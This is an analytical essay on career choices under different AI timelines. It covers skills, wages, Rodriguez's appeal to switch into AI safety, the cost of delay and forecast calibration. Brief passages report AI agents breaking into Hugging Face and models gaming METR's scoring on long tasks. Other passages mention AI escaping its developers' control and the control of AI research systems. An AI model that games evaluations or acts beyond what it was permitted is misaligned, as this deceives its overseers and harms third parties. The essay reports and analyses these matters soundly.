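The break-even rule for training gives undergraduates a rough guide. For a student who has two years of study left but could start useful work now, finishing the degree must double their yearly output to be worth it if the work can matter for only four more years. The required increase falls to 40% if the work can matter for seven years, and to about 7% if it can matter for thirty. Students who can't yet get useful work have little reason to leave on any of these timelines.

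Students can also test a path before giving anything up. Elena did this in her summer holidays, and Sneha Revanur was still at high school when she organised students against a California ballot measure on the use of algorithms in bail decisions. Her network became Encode, a youth movement that later sponsored a state law on AI transparency. Another option is a leave of absence, which lets a student return if the job goes badly or the forecast proves wrong. The person who wrote the June post on master's degrees took one.

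### Skills that may gain value

In Todd, *I'm publishing a book*, he complained that career advice still often leads people towards traditional paths such as law and medicine when AGI may be coming. The new skills chapter, 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, tells readers not to train as lawyers, accountants, writers or translators without thinking seriously about AI. It recommends skills that are valuable today and that also meet at least two of four tests:

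- AI finds them hard to learn. This includes complex physical work in unpredictable places, and long, messy projects whose success nobody can measure quickly.
- They become more useful as AI improves. Examples include directing AI agents, choosing which scientific problems to give them, and building data centres.
- They produce something people would buy much more of if it were cheaper. Most people file one tax return a year whatever it costs, but they might use far more healthcare.
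- Other workers can't learn them quickly, so a shortage lasts long enough to raise pay.

A tailor of handmade suits passes the first test but not the second, because better AI doesn't make the suits more useful. A waiter in an expensive restaurant may keep a job for a long time, but many others could learn to do it. Electricians who specialise in data centres do better. According to the guide, electricians in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, earn 37% more than the national average. That figure compares places at one time, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from AI.

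Partial automation can help the workers it affects. Todd said that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so AI that sped up this part would raise their output by 20% or 30%. Gains of that size would require AI to make image analysis two or three times as fast. Hospitals may then want more radiologists, because each one achieves more.

Bank clerks went through both stages. Cash machines cut the average number of clerks in a branch from 21 to 13, but this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the total number of clerks rose for about two decades. The total fell after customers moved to online banking. Todd expects other jobs to follow the same pattern at different times, and thinks the change could come suddenly. If AI can do 0.5% of a job and its share grows eightfold a year, it can do 4% after one year, 32% after two and all of it during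 the third.

### Automating 99% of work, or all of it

Todd used an economic model from Epoch AI, a research institute, to see what might happen to wages. In one scenario, AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. Average wages rise tenfold by about 2037, then collapse to zero. In another scenario, people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, and wages keep rising.

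A production formula in Steele and Cruz (2026), *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, helps to explain the difference:

Y = [αA^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is the work done by technology, H is the work done by people, and α is the weight given to technology. ρ determines how easily technology and people can replace each other, which economists measure as σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Jennifer Steele and Isabella Cruz start with 10 units each of A and H, weight them equally, and then double A. The output figures below are theirs, and the other rows follow from the formula.

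| After technology doubles | Hard to replace people (σ = 0.5) | Easy to replace people (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Output, from 10 | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| Gain in the value of an extra hour of human work | 78% | 8% |
| Share of output going to workers, from 50% | 67% | 36% |

If people must do the last 1% of tasks, they are hard to replace in the economy as a whole, and that 1% becomes scarcer and more valuable as machines produce more. Once machines can do those tasks too, nobody needs to pay a person more than a machine would cost, and machines get cheaper as their number grows.

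Todd suggested that the last 1% might include giving instructions to AI systems and work that people want a human to do, such as childcare or art. He called the idea very controversial and didn't know which outcome was more likely. Even without full automation, human wages might fall because the AI economy could make much better use of scarce energy than people could.

He therefore advises people to move between skills as their value changes, rather than look for one that will be safe forever. He thought it hardly mattered which jobs would survive in 40 years, because by then either AI would have caused a catastrophe or society would probably be 100 or 1,000 times richer and able to meet everyone's needs. But this overlooks his own slow scenario, in which people may have ordinary careers for decades. Also, in a rich world where wages had collapsed, people who owned little would depend on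 others agreeing to share the wealth. Todd did acknowledge that AI would probably increase inequality in the long run.

### Plumbing and medicine

By this reasoning, a student who could become a consultant shouldn't become a plumber just to avoid AI. Todd expects plumbers' wages to grow faster than those in many office jobs, but from a lower level. If a consultant earned twice as much as a plumber, and plumbers' pay grew 3 percentage points faster each year, the plumber would need over 20 years to catch up. If it grew 10 points faster, the plumber would need about seven years. He would rather the student looked for office work that depends on management, social skills or messy problems. He thinks the case for a trade is stronger than it used to be for someone undecided between that and college.

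The job market for young workers partly supports that last point. In August, Ma (2026) reported that entry-level corporate jobs were drying up while demand for skilled trades was booming. The cause is less clear. Steele and Cruz review one study that found employment falling by up to 13% among early- to mid-career workers in the jobs AI could most fully automate, and another in which remote work explained the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI did. The two effects are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are often the same ones AI can do.

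Steele and Cruz's own research tests Todd's advice more broadly. They compared existing projections of how far AI could automate each occupation, then made another using data on ChatGPT use at work and 1.9 million queries that people sent to Anthropic's Claude in one week of August 2025. They matched the Claude queries to 17,659 work tasks. For the tasks with the most queries, they assumed AI could do 80% of the work. About 85% of tasks had no queries, and for these they assumed 5%. They assumed 40% for tasks such as teaching and counselling, where people mostly asked Claude for help and kept control.

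The projections differed widely. Genetic counsellors topped one list of exposed jobs, and wastewater treatment operators topped another. Steele and Cruz averaged five projections, including their own, and compared the results with median pay in 863 occupations.

Healthcare had the most occupations with above-median pay and below-median exposure to AI. By level of training, skilled workers without a bachelor's degree, such as plumbers, carpenters and dental hygienists, had the best combination of pay and exposure. Management, finance, computing, engineering and law paid well but were more exposed than average.

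This partly contradicts Todd, because it shows that avoiding AI doesn't always mean accepting low pay. But "above-median" in the study means more than about $58,000 a year in 2022, far below what many consultants earn. Todd's advice still looks reasonable for the student with an offer from a consulting firm. It is weaker for someone whose likely alternative is routine office work, which Steele and Cruz found is both lower paid and highly exposed to AI.

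The two also seem to disagree about medicine. Steele and Cruz place doctors among the well-paid, less exposed occupations, while Todd says spending eight years in medical school is much riskier than before. The difference arises because the study compares jobs as they are now and leaves out training time, which matters a great deal if AI may transform the work before training ends. Nursing or dental hygiene may meet both standards, since people can qualify much sooner and, by Todd's third test, demand for healthcare should keep growing.

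Management is harder to judge. Todd expects AI to make good managers more valuable, but the study classes most management jobs as highly exposed. Exposure only means AI could do some of the tasks, and Steele and Cruz stress that demand for an exposed job can rise. They also found that occupations where people often used Claude as a helper paid up to $7,000 more than those where people often delegated work to it. This fits Todd's view, but the data didn't distinguish work use from personal use.

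The study has other limits for someone choosing a career in late 2026. The percentages assigned to each task were assumptions. The pay figures come from 2022 and the usage data from 2025, before AI systems became much better at coding on their own. The results count occupations, so they don't show how many vacancies each field has. The study has no forecast of when AGI might arrive, so it is most useful for the slow scenario and the early years of the medium one.

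### Narayanan's case for building skills now

In July the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told a machine learning conference in Seoul that now is the best time to build skills. He published the talk as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said that if AI will replace most of what people do within a few years, they may be right to make as much money as possible before their skills lose value. But if AI will make people more capable, he argued, those who spend the next few years only chasing money will miss the best chance in history to learn skills that work well with it. He expects the second outcome, and recommends developing judgement, taste and initiative alongside technical skills.

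Narayanan describes AI's effect on the economy in four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users try them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software. When factory owners first got electricity, they replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took about 40 years to learn to put power wherever it was needed and rebuild factories around the assembly line, which also required new training and labour laws.

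He and Todd both think people should learn skills that complement AI, and they expect jobs to change a great deal. Todd's guide also lists reasons for slow adoption, including cautious institutions and a shortage of robots. Companies make robots only in the millions, and doing all physical work might take a billion.

Todd and Narayanan differ on what happens if AI begins to improve itself. Todd thinks automated AI research could quickly produce a digital worker able to do almost any job on a computer, and he considers this likely enough in the next few years to plan around. Narayanan says his framework holds unless there is a break with the past, possibly caused by self-improving AI. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because he thinks nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, there should be time for a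 degree or a long apprenticeship in a complementary skill to prove worthwhile.

But his argument is about employment, while most of Todd's urgency comes from the risk of catastrophe. Someone could accept that businesses will take decades to adapt and still hurry to work on AI safety. An AI system that escaped its developers' control, or a small group that used one to seize power, could do enormous harm long before most businesses had adapted.

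## Autumn 2026: a call to switch to AI safety at once

On 30 November 2026 Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked listeners who could work on AI safety to start moving into it immediately. She wanted them to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She was speaking to people who already thought that superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) might be only a year or two away. She said quite a few of them had the same plans for the following year as they'd had five years earlier.

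Her call included people working in global health and animal welfare. She found it extremely painful to ask them to stop, but she wanted them in particular because they had spent years thinking hard about which problems matter most. She said they could go back to their old work if the world got through this period safely.

When such people had previously asked Rodriguez whether to switch, she had said things like "Yeah, maybe", because many were already saving children's lives or sparing animals from cruelty. 80,000 Hours had also said, when it announced its focus on AGI in 2025, that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI. Rodriguez now saw little uncertainty about what mattered most and said she would stop hedging. In one respect this followed the 2025 strategy, in which 80,000 Hours had written that it expected events to speed up and wanted to respond as they changed.

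Rodriguez was giving her own view, though 80,000 Hours published it on its podcast and in its newsletter. Writing in the first person, she said she would have liked to spend 2027 working normal hours and thinking about a second child, but didn't think she could live with having done so if that turned out to be the last year she could help. The menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, which the organisation last changed in September, still listed factory farming and global health among its core problems. Five days before the appeal, her colleague Rob Wiblin had written in the organisation's *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that most people cannot switch to AI full time.

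The appeal followed five months of alarming news. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its Astra model was so good at hacking. It then released Astra even though, according to Rodriguez in October, the testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. In early November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines. Later that month the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described in *AI #196* a rapid series of mathematical proofs by AI, including one of the Riemann Hypothesis. Rodriguez concluded that the world could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, though she allowed there might be more time.

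### What Zabel thinks people should do

For advice on what to do, Rodriguez turned to Claire Zabel, whose team at Coefficient Giving plans for short timelines. In Rodriguez's summary, Zabel thinks most people should influence AI companies, influence policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that can pay off quickly. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving has funded 80,000 Hours and some of the groups she recommended.

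All three kinds of work can produce results within a year. The list leaves out most of what Ord defended in March, such as founding a field or rising through the ranks of government, because those projects would achieve nothing in time if AI companies handed their research over to AI in 2027.

Companies can change course without waiting for a law, so influencing them may be the fastest of the three. People can do it as employees or as outside advocates. Rodriguez cited Nightingale and the Midas Project as examples of advocates, which tell the public what AI companies are doing. Zabel advised people already at a leading company that how they use their voice might matter more than anything else they do there. Rodriguez added that their voice counts only until AI can do their job.

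Wiblin had written to the same employees on 22 October. According to the newsletter archive of 80,000 Hours (2026), he suggested eight changes to their strategy. He told them to ask whether their current project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, or to stop it from going disastrously wrong, and to move immediately if it wasn't. A researcher whose project will produce good results in 2029 would fail this test, but would be right to move only if AI is likely to arrive before then or if the new project would also be useful later.

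In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin explained on 3 November why he thought employees had this power over their companies. Companies fear that their staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. Many employees also want their company to behave well. He asked for more people to object loudly inside companies, and sometimes to resign and speak in public. He also wanted more investigative journalists and well-informed critics outside, since governments would often be too slow.

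Employees who speak up take a risk. Wiblin's complaints about the companies that autumn included "dubious firings" and new contract clauses that gag staff, and in October he wrote that OpenAI had fired three people who were working to keep its models monitorable. Employees may be safer acting together than alone. Astral Codex Ten reported in September that Pamela Mishkin had organised a coalition of concerned staff across the major companies, and that Cassie Pritchard was trying to start a trade union focused on safety.

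Some campaigners reject working on safety from inside AI companies. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. She called one well-known safety researcher who had joined the company a sellout. Her objection does not apply to Zabel's other suggestion, pressing the companies from outside. Newcomers also face a practical problem inside the companies, because someone hired in March 2027 will have had little time to earn colleagues' trust before the end of that year. Zabel's advice about using one's voice therefore suits established employees much better.

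### How fast policy can move

For policy work, Rodriguez suggested working at groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project to push for strong state laws, or joining government offices that deal directly with AI. How much either approach can achieve in a year depends heavily on whose agreement it needs.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considered which AI laws Congress could pass after the November elections. Democrats had won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which he thought an AI bill could probably get. But President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin therefore looked first to measures both parties already support. Congress could require companies to stop China from stealing their models,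 tighten export controls on chips, or protect employees who report dangers.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, wanted AI companies to pause or slow down sharply within 6 to 12 months, because he thought superintelligence might arrive in early 2028 if nobody slowed it down. He preferred to press the companies directly or lobby California for a law or an executive order. He thought lobbying in Washington would become promising only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

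Wiblin's bipartisan measures could all pass in 2027 and still leave companies free to automate their research. Jurkovic's plan would do more but depends on more things going right. Work in California also depends partly on Congress, because Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill that, according to Wiblin, would cancel most of the main AI laws that California, Illinois and New York have passed. Someone with experience of Congress might help a state law most by defending it in Congress.

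Jurkovic also thought that most people in nontechnical AI safety jobs were not doing anything likely to help within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a newcomer could do what Rodriguez asked and find a job in AI safety, but still have little effect by the end of 2027. For instance, a recruiter whose students finish training in 2029 adds almost nothing on a one-year timeline. An applicant who accepts Zabel's reasoning should ask each employer what it expects to finish next year.

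For research that produces useful results quickly, Rodriguez named METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, which test how risky AI models are. Jurkovic's list shows how such tests could support a pause. A government or a group of companies that agreed to slow down would need to measure AI progress, how much AI was automating research, and how each company was using its computing power. Investigators working inside the companies could also look for hidden abilities and misbehaviour, and finding them would give others a reason to agree to a pause. Jurkovic wanted some people to keep working on alignment, especially on controlling the first AI systems that do AI research, in case superintelligence came soon anyway.

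### What a month's delay costs

Rodriguez told people not to put off thinking about the decision until February, and used an argument from Zabel to explain why. If a person has a year and needs three months to learn the field, find a job and get up to speed, nine useful months remain. Waiting one month loses more than 10% of that time.

In general, someone with T months left who needs s months to switch will have T − s useful months. A delay of d months therefore costs this share of what they could have done:

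d/(T − s)

With T = 12, s = 3 and d = 1, the loss is 1/9, or 11%. With five years left (T = 60), it is 1/57, or 1.8%.

Rodriguez believed that people might have only a year, so the calculation should also include the chance that they have longer. If one, five and twelve years are equally likely, the useful months are 9, 57 or 141, an average of 69. A month's delay then uses up 1/69 of that average, or 1.4%.

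This treats every month as equally valuable. Cotton-Barratt's argument that early AI is more neglected suggests that months on the one-year timeline should count for more. If each is worth ten times as much as a month on the others, the cost becomes

(10 + 1 + 1)/(10 × 9 + 57 + 141) = 12/288, or about 4%.

| What the person believes | Cost of waiting one month | Cost of waiting two months |
|---|---|---|
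| One year left | 11% | 22% |
| Five years left | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Twelve years left | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| One, five and twelve years equally likely | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| The same, with months in the one-year case worth ten times as much | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| 10% chance of one year, 45% each of five and twelve, with the same tenfold weight | 1.9% | 3.9% |

The factor of ten is a guess, though it falls between the 3 and 15 implied by the estimates of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues. In its January note, Forethought valued the future 30 to 50% more highly if AI arrives later, which is a reason to use a lower factor. Dividing ten by 1.4 gives about seven, which would reduce the loss caused by a month's delay from 4.2% to 3.4%.

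A 4% loss makes pointless delay a mistake, but a better job can easily make up for it. On the tenfold weighting, an extra month of searching is worthwhile if it leads to a job in which the person does at least 4.3% more good each month. Someone certain of having only a year would need a gain of more than 12.5%. Differences between jobs are often much larger than that, and 80,000 Hours itself thinks that fit can make a hundredfold difference. Someone with a promising application under way therefore shouldn't accept a poor offer just to start in January.

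If switching takes six months instead of three, only six useful months remain on the one-year timeline, and a month's delay removes 17% of them. If switching takes a year, none remain, and by Lawsen's reasoning this person should plan for the longer timelines, however likely the short one is.

Zabel's calculation also leaves out the good people do in the month before they switch. An employee of a good malaria charity who waits until January keeps preventing deaths in December. The loss from waiting is therefore the good done by a month in the new job minus the good done by a month in the old one. For someone whose current job does no particular good, the two calculations give about the same result.

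People lose far more useful time through long delays. Rodriguez described a blog post by Calum Best, who moved from global health to AI safety after being stuck for two years because the decision felt so big. On the three equally likely timelines, a person who delayed for two years would lose 28% of their expected useful months, or 48% with the tenfold weighting. Best advised making the decision smaller. Rodriguez suggested starting with one application, one conversation or one evening of reading, since a person who does this loses almost nothing if AI turns out to be far off.

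### Whether there are enough jobs

Rodriguez said that most of the work she described was badly understaffed, and that many good organisations couldn't grow fast enough because they couldn't find the right people. She also said substantial funding was available for good projects. Yet Successif's advisers had seen hundreds of people apply for a single post. Organisations can struggle to hire despite so many applicants because they want people who already understand the field and can do good work with little direction.

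Advertised vacancies give a rough idea of how many newcomers the field could take. Zurek's figures implied about 125 AI postings a month on the 80,000 Hours job board in 2025 and early 2026. If 1,000 people answered Rodriguez's appeal and each sent three applications in December, each posting would receive an average of about 24 more applications. Employers who already get hundreds could cope with that. But if each posting was for one job, at least 875 of the 1,000 would still be looking at the end of the month, even if the group beat every other applicant.

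The real number of openings in late 2026 was probably higher, because funding had grown quickly and some employers hire without advertising. In September, Astral Codex Ten listed several new opportunities. Coefficient Giving was offering founders up to $2 million to develop an idea for technical AI safety work and up to $20 million to build an organisation. The new Mathematical AI Safety Institute wanted to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians in the San Francisco Bay Area by January and to grow to between 30 and 100 by September 2027.

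These plans also show that growth is slow even with plenty of money. Mathematicians who join in September 2027 would miss nine of the twelve months after Rodriguez's appeal. A founder who wins a grant in January has to hire staff before the money has much effect. On a one-year timeline, experienced people who can start at once are therefore worth more than the same number hired in autumn 2027.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also found it much harder to advise readers who weren't founders, mathematicians or employees of AI companies. He was still working out a good answer for them and offered what he called a "boring boilerplate list", which included contacting 80,000 Hours. He warned that its human advisers were very busy and saw people only occasionally. Rodriguez suggested starting with the organisation's AI adviser, which looks for suitable jobs and projects and then helps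 people keep to their plans. Her example of someone it could help was Anca Florescu, who had spent about 15 years running operations at an education company.

Rodriguez acknowledged that the switch could be hard. She thought she would struggle with rejection herself, and recalled that applying for effective altruism jobs had brought some of the lowest moments of her twenties. Applicants might hear nothing back. Her colleagues who advise career changers told her that people reasonably often drop out once they see how much work it takes. She gave no numbers, so it isn't clear whether three months is a typical switching time or the time a well-prepared person needs. Zabel's calculation works best for people who finish the switch, so its 11% figure is a poor guide to the average person who starts one.

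She recommended taking an online course and then writing or building something that employers could see. Her colleague Luca had built a platform to match people with AI safety jobs, and someone who had seen it recommended him when 80,000 Hours needed new tools for its job board. This fits Successif's finding that visible projects help more than long study, but Luca's project happened to match what an employer needed.

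The low chance of success matters much more to people who resign first. Suppose someone leaves a useful job, spends three months preparing and has a 1 in 4 chance of then working in AI safety for the remaining nine months of the year. If they do nothing else useful that year, the AI job must do more than 5.3 times as much good each month as the old one for resigning to be worthwhile (12 ÷ (9 × ¼)). Someone who applies while still employed gives up some evenings, but otherwise needs only an offer better than their current job. Rodriguez asked people to make a plan and apply by Christmas, which they can do without resigning.

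### Leaving another cause

Rodriguez told people working on other problems that they could return to their work if the world survived. That is a fair answer for someone whose project can wait, such as a researcher writing a report on farming policy. It's less satisfactory for someone whose work saves lives now, because returning in 2029 can't save a child who died of malaria in 2027. The loss depends partly on how easily the charity can replace the worker, and may be large if its director and several experienced managers leave in the same month.

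People also disagree about how much work would be left for those who switch and later return. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion from before the appeal, includes an argument that safe AI might not end factory farming quickly, because even if AI invented cheap cultured meat, companies would probably need years to build the factories. A commenter thought this could happen much faster. If the slower estimate is right, an animal advocate who switches for a year or two will still have plenty to do afterwards, though campaigns that depended on them may have lost ground.

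An operations manager who reads Rodriguez's appeal can usefully weigh it against Ajeya Cotra's suggestion that some generalists move from AI to biosecurity. If the manager would be one of hundreds of applicants in AI but could start a neglected biosecurity project next month, the project may reduce more risk, even though AI is the larger danger.

Wiblin's article of 25 November was for people who can't switch at all. He pointed out that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet rank it among their most important issues. He thought the public could probably have a larger effect than the AI companies, because politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. His first suggestion was to tell friends, relatives and colleagues candidly about one's concerns, which might also lead someone else to take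 a full-time job. Astral Codex Ten suggested small political donations, because some candidates can't accept certain kinds of institutional money.

Two and a half weeks before the appeal, Mowshowitz warned in *AI #194* against planning too heavily for one year. He agreed that there was a substantial risk of passing the point of no return in 2027, but he thought people had changed their forecasts too much after METR's report, partly because they had changed them too little before it. He told readers to be ready for a wild 2027 and also for a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal.

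A worker with an offer in AI safety can prepare for both short and long timelines by asking their employer for a year's leave before resigning. If the employer agrees, the worker can start in January and still have a job to return to in 2028. If the employer refuses, the decision depends more on how useful the work would be if advanced AI took another ten years to arrive. Testing AI models or helping to write safety laws would probably still be worth doing then, as would many other jobs on Zabel's list. Someone hired only to help win a pause by the end of 2027 might have to look for work again.

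## December 2026: how well calibrated have the updates been?

Forecasters have revised their dates for advanced AI several times since 2020, and career advice has changed with them. Judging these changes means asking whether the probabilities were reasonable, whether the advice followed from them, and whether the people who took it did more good. The answers can differ, since an adviser who reasonably gave AGI a 40% chance by 2030 might still have told the wrong students to leave university. It is also possible that hundreds of people moved into useful work because of a poor forecast.

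### Why one event cannot settle it

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, but AGI will arrive at most once. A claim that AGI is "close" can't be proven wrong unless it includes a date.

Even a dated forecast proves little by itself. Suppose Anna gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and Ben gives it 10%. The evidence would favour Anna by 5 to 1 if it arrives by then, but Ben by only 1.8 to 1 (0.9 ÷ 0.5) if it doesn't. Neither result would show that either of them had reasoned badly.

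Forecasts of smaller events can provide more evidence, and sooner. If Anna puts 80% on each of ten AI events happening within a year, Ben puts 50% on each, and eight happen, the evidence favours Anna by about 6.9 to 1 (0.8⁸ × 0.2² ÷ 0.5¹⁰), which is stronger evidence than AGI itself would have provided. This assumes the events are independent. One strong new model can raise scores on ten benchmarks at once, and then eight successes are little more evidence than one. Anna might also be right about benchmarks but wrong about how close that progress brings AGI.

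Todd's 2025 article made forecasts of this kind. He was, if anything, too cautious about task lengths and mathematics, but two subjects are too few to establish a pattern.

### Dates that moved in both directions

Besides Metaculus and 80,000 Hours, three sources of forecasts matter here. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, and published their latest forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had long been sceptical of very short timelines, but explained why he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

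| Forecaster | When | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | August 2025 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes several set tests | April 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | The same | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | March 2025 | General AI: harder tests, including assembling a model car | 2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | The same | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 and 2026 | Kokotajlo's version: AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Medians moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026; Kokotajlo's was 2030 in Ord's March essay |
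| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if AGI comes before 2100 |
| Todd | March 2025 | AI with transformative effects | About even odds by 2030 |
| 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | Transformative AI | 40% within a few years, 30% later but before 2036 |
| Patel | Early 2026 | Superintelligence | At least most of a decade away |
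| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |

The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median probability of that was 80%. Together, these figures imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. 80,000 Hours gives the same probability to transformative AI within a few years. The institute's demanding definition explains part of the gap, since AI could transform the world before it outdoes professionals in every office job, but definitions are unlikely to explain a difference of two decades.

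Two Metaculus forecasts have moved later, so the evidence has not all pointed towards shorter timelines. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the expected wait for weakly general AI grew from about 20 months to about 25. The forecast for general AI, which 80,000 Hours cited when it changed its strategy, moved more than two years later in the 16 months after that change. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours narrowed its job board in response to new models. Narrowing it may still have been right, since 80,000 Hours had already called the general AI question a mediocre guide. But an organisation that cites a forecast when it shortens also owes its readers an explanation if the forecast later lengthens.

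The direction of past revisions is a rough test of calibration. People who expect to shorten their timelines next year should shorten them now, so the direction of a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. From 2020 to 2024, nearly all the best-known revisions shortened timelines, which suggests that forecasters were reacting too slowly. In 2025 and 2026, some revisions shortened timelines and others lengthened them.

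### What task lengths can show

METR's time horizons offer a somewhat cleaner record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. Soon afterwards, *METR Time Horizons* compared three possible trends: horizons could keep doubling every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold a year; double every seven months, as METR had first estimated; or start on the fast trend and fall back to the slow one by the end of 2026.

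According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, by early 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours. On the slow trend, the horizon would have been about 6.5 hours after three months, and on the fast one about 8.7. METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 61 hours, which includes both predictions, even though the 12-hour estimate is closer to the fast one. METR also judged that at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate, often because the model had gamed the scoring. The original tasks no longer give reliable values beyond 16 hours, so nobody can tell at this success rate which of the three trends came true.

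The 80% horizon is still short enough to measure. It rose from 27 minutes to about three hours between late 2025 and September 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. On the slow trend, it would have reached only about 75 minutes. This is a rough comparison across two versions of METR's test, but it is better evidence of speed than the headline figure. The 80% horizon is also closer to what an employer cares about, because an assistant that fails half the time needs someone to check everything it does.

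### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Task lengths measure what AI can do, but the shortest timelines depend on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Until 2026 most of the evidence on this was poor. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes trials in which the tools of early 2025 had slowed experienced programmers down and newer ones seemed to speed them up, though by then METR no longer trusted the trial's method. In May, METR (2026) wrote that a staff survey Anthropic had used to judge the risk from automated research also provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), some Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls in October that the latest model made them 12 times as fast, and METR again treated this figure as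 very weak evidence.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked at Anthropic, where they could see benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and interview about fifteen employees. METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise it. The main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

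Earlier estimates were mostly lower, but several measured something else. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that each Anthropic researcher's total output had more than doubled if the code they produced was of the same quality as before. He based this on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagreed. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports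 that the private version called it plausible that it had.

| Estimate | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI*, earlier in 2026 | AI's effect on overall progress | 1.15–1.2 |
| Kwa, July | One researcher's output at Anthropic | More than 2 |
| Anthropic, August | AI's effect on research speed | "Not yet" 2 in public; just under 2 in private |
| METR, November | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index, whatever the cause | 1.9 |
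| METR, November | Overall judgement of Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 |

METR's figures include causes other than AI, and METR guessed that using AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI multiplied progress by roughly 1.7. At the bottom of METR's range, where the pace rose to only 1.3 times the old one, the same calculation gives about 1.2, which is consistent with the earlier estimate.

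It is harder to say how far to trust the doubling. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this drop might be because Anthropic's older models scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

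In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed possible causes of an apparent jump. Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals, or spent unusually heavily on one round of training. AI might be learning general skills that help with long tasks. Or it might be making Anthropic's researchers far more productive, which Todd did not then believe. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The first explanation is still possible, given the 1.4 figure and METR's doubts about late 2025, when it thinks causes other than AI played a large part.

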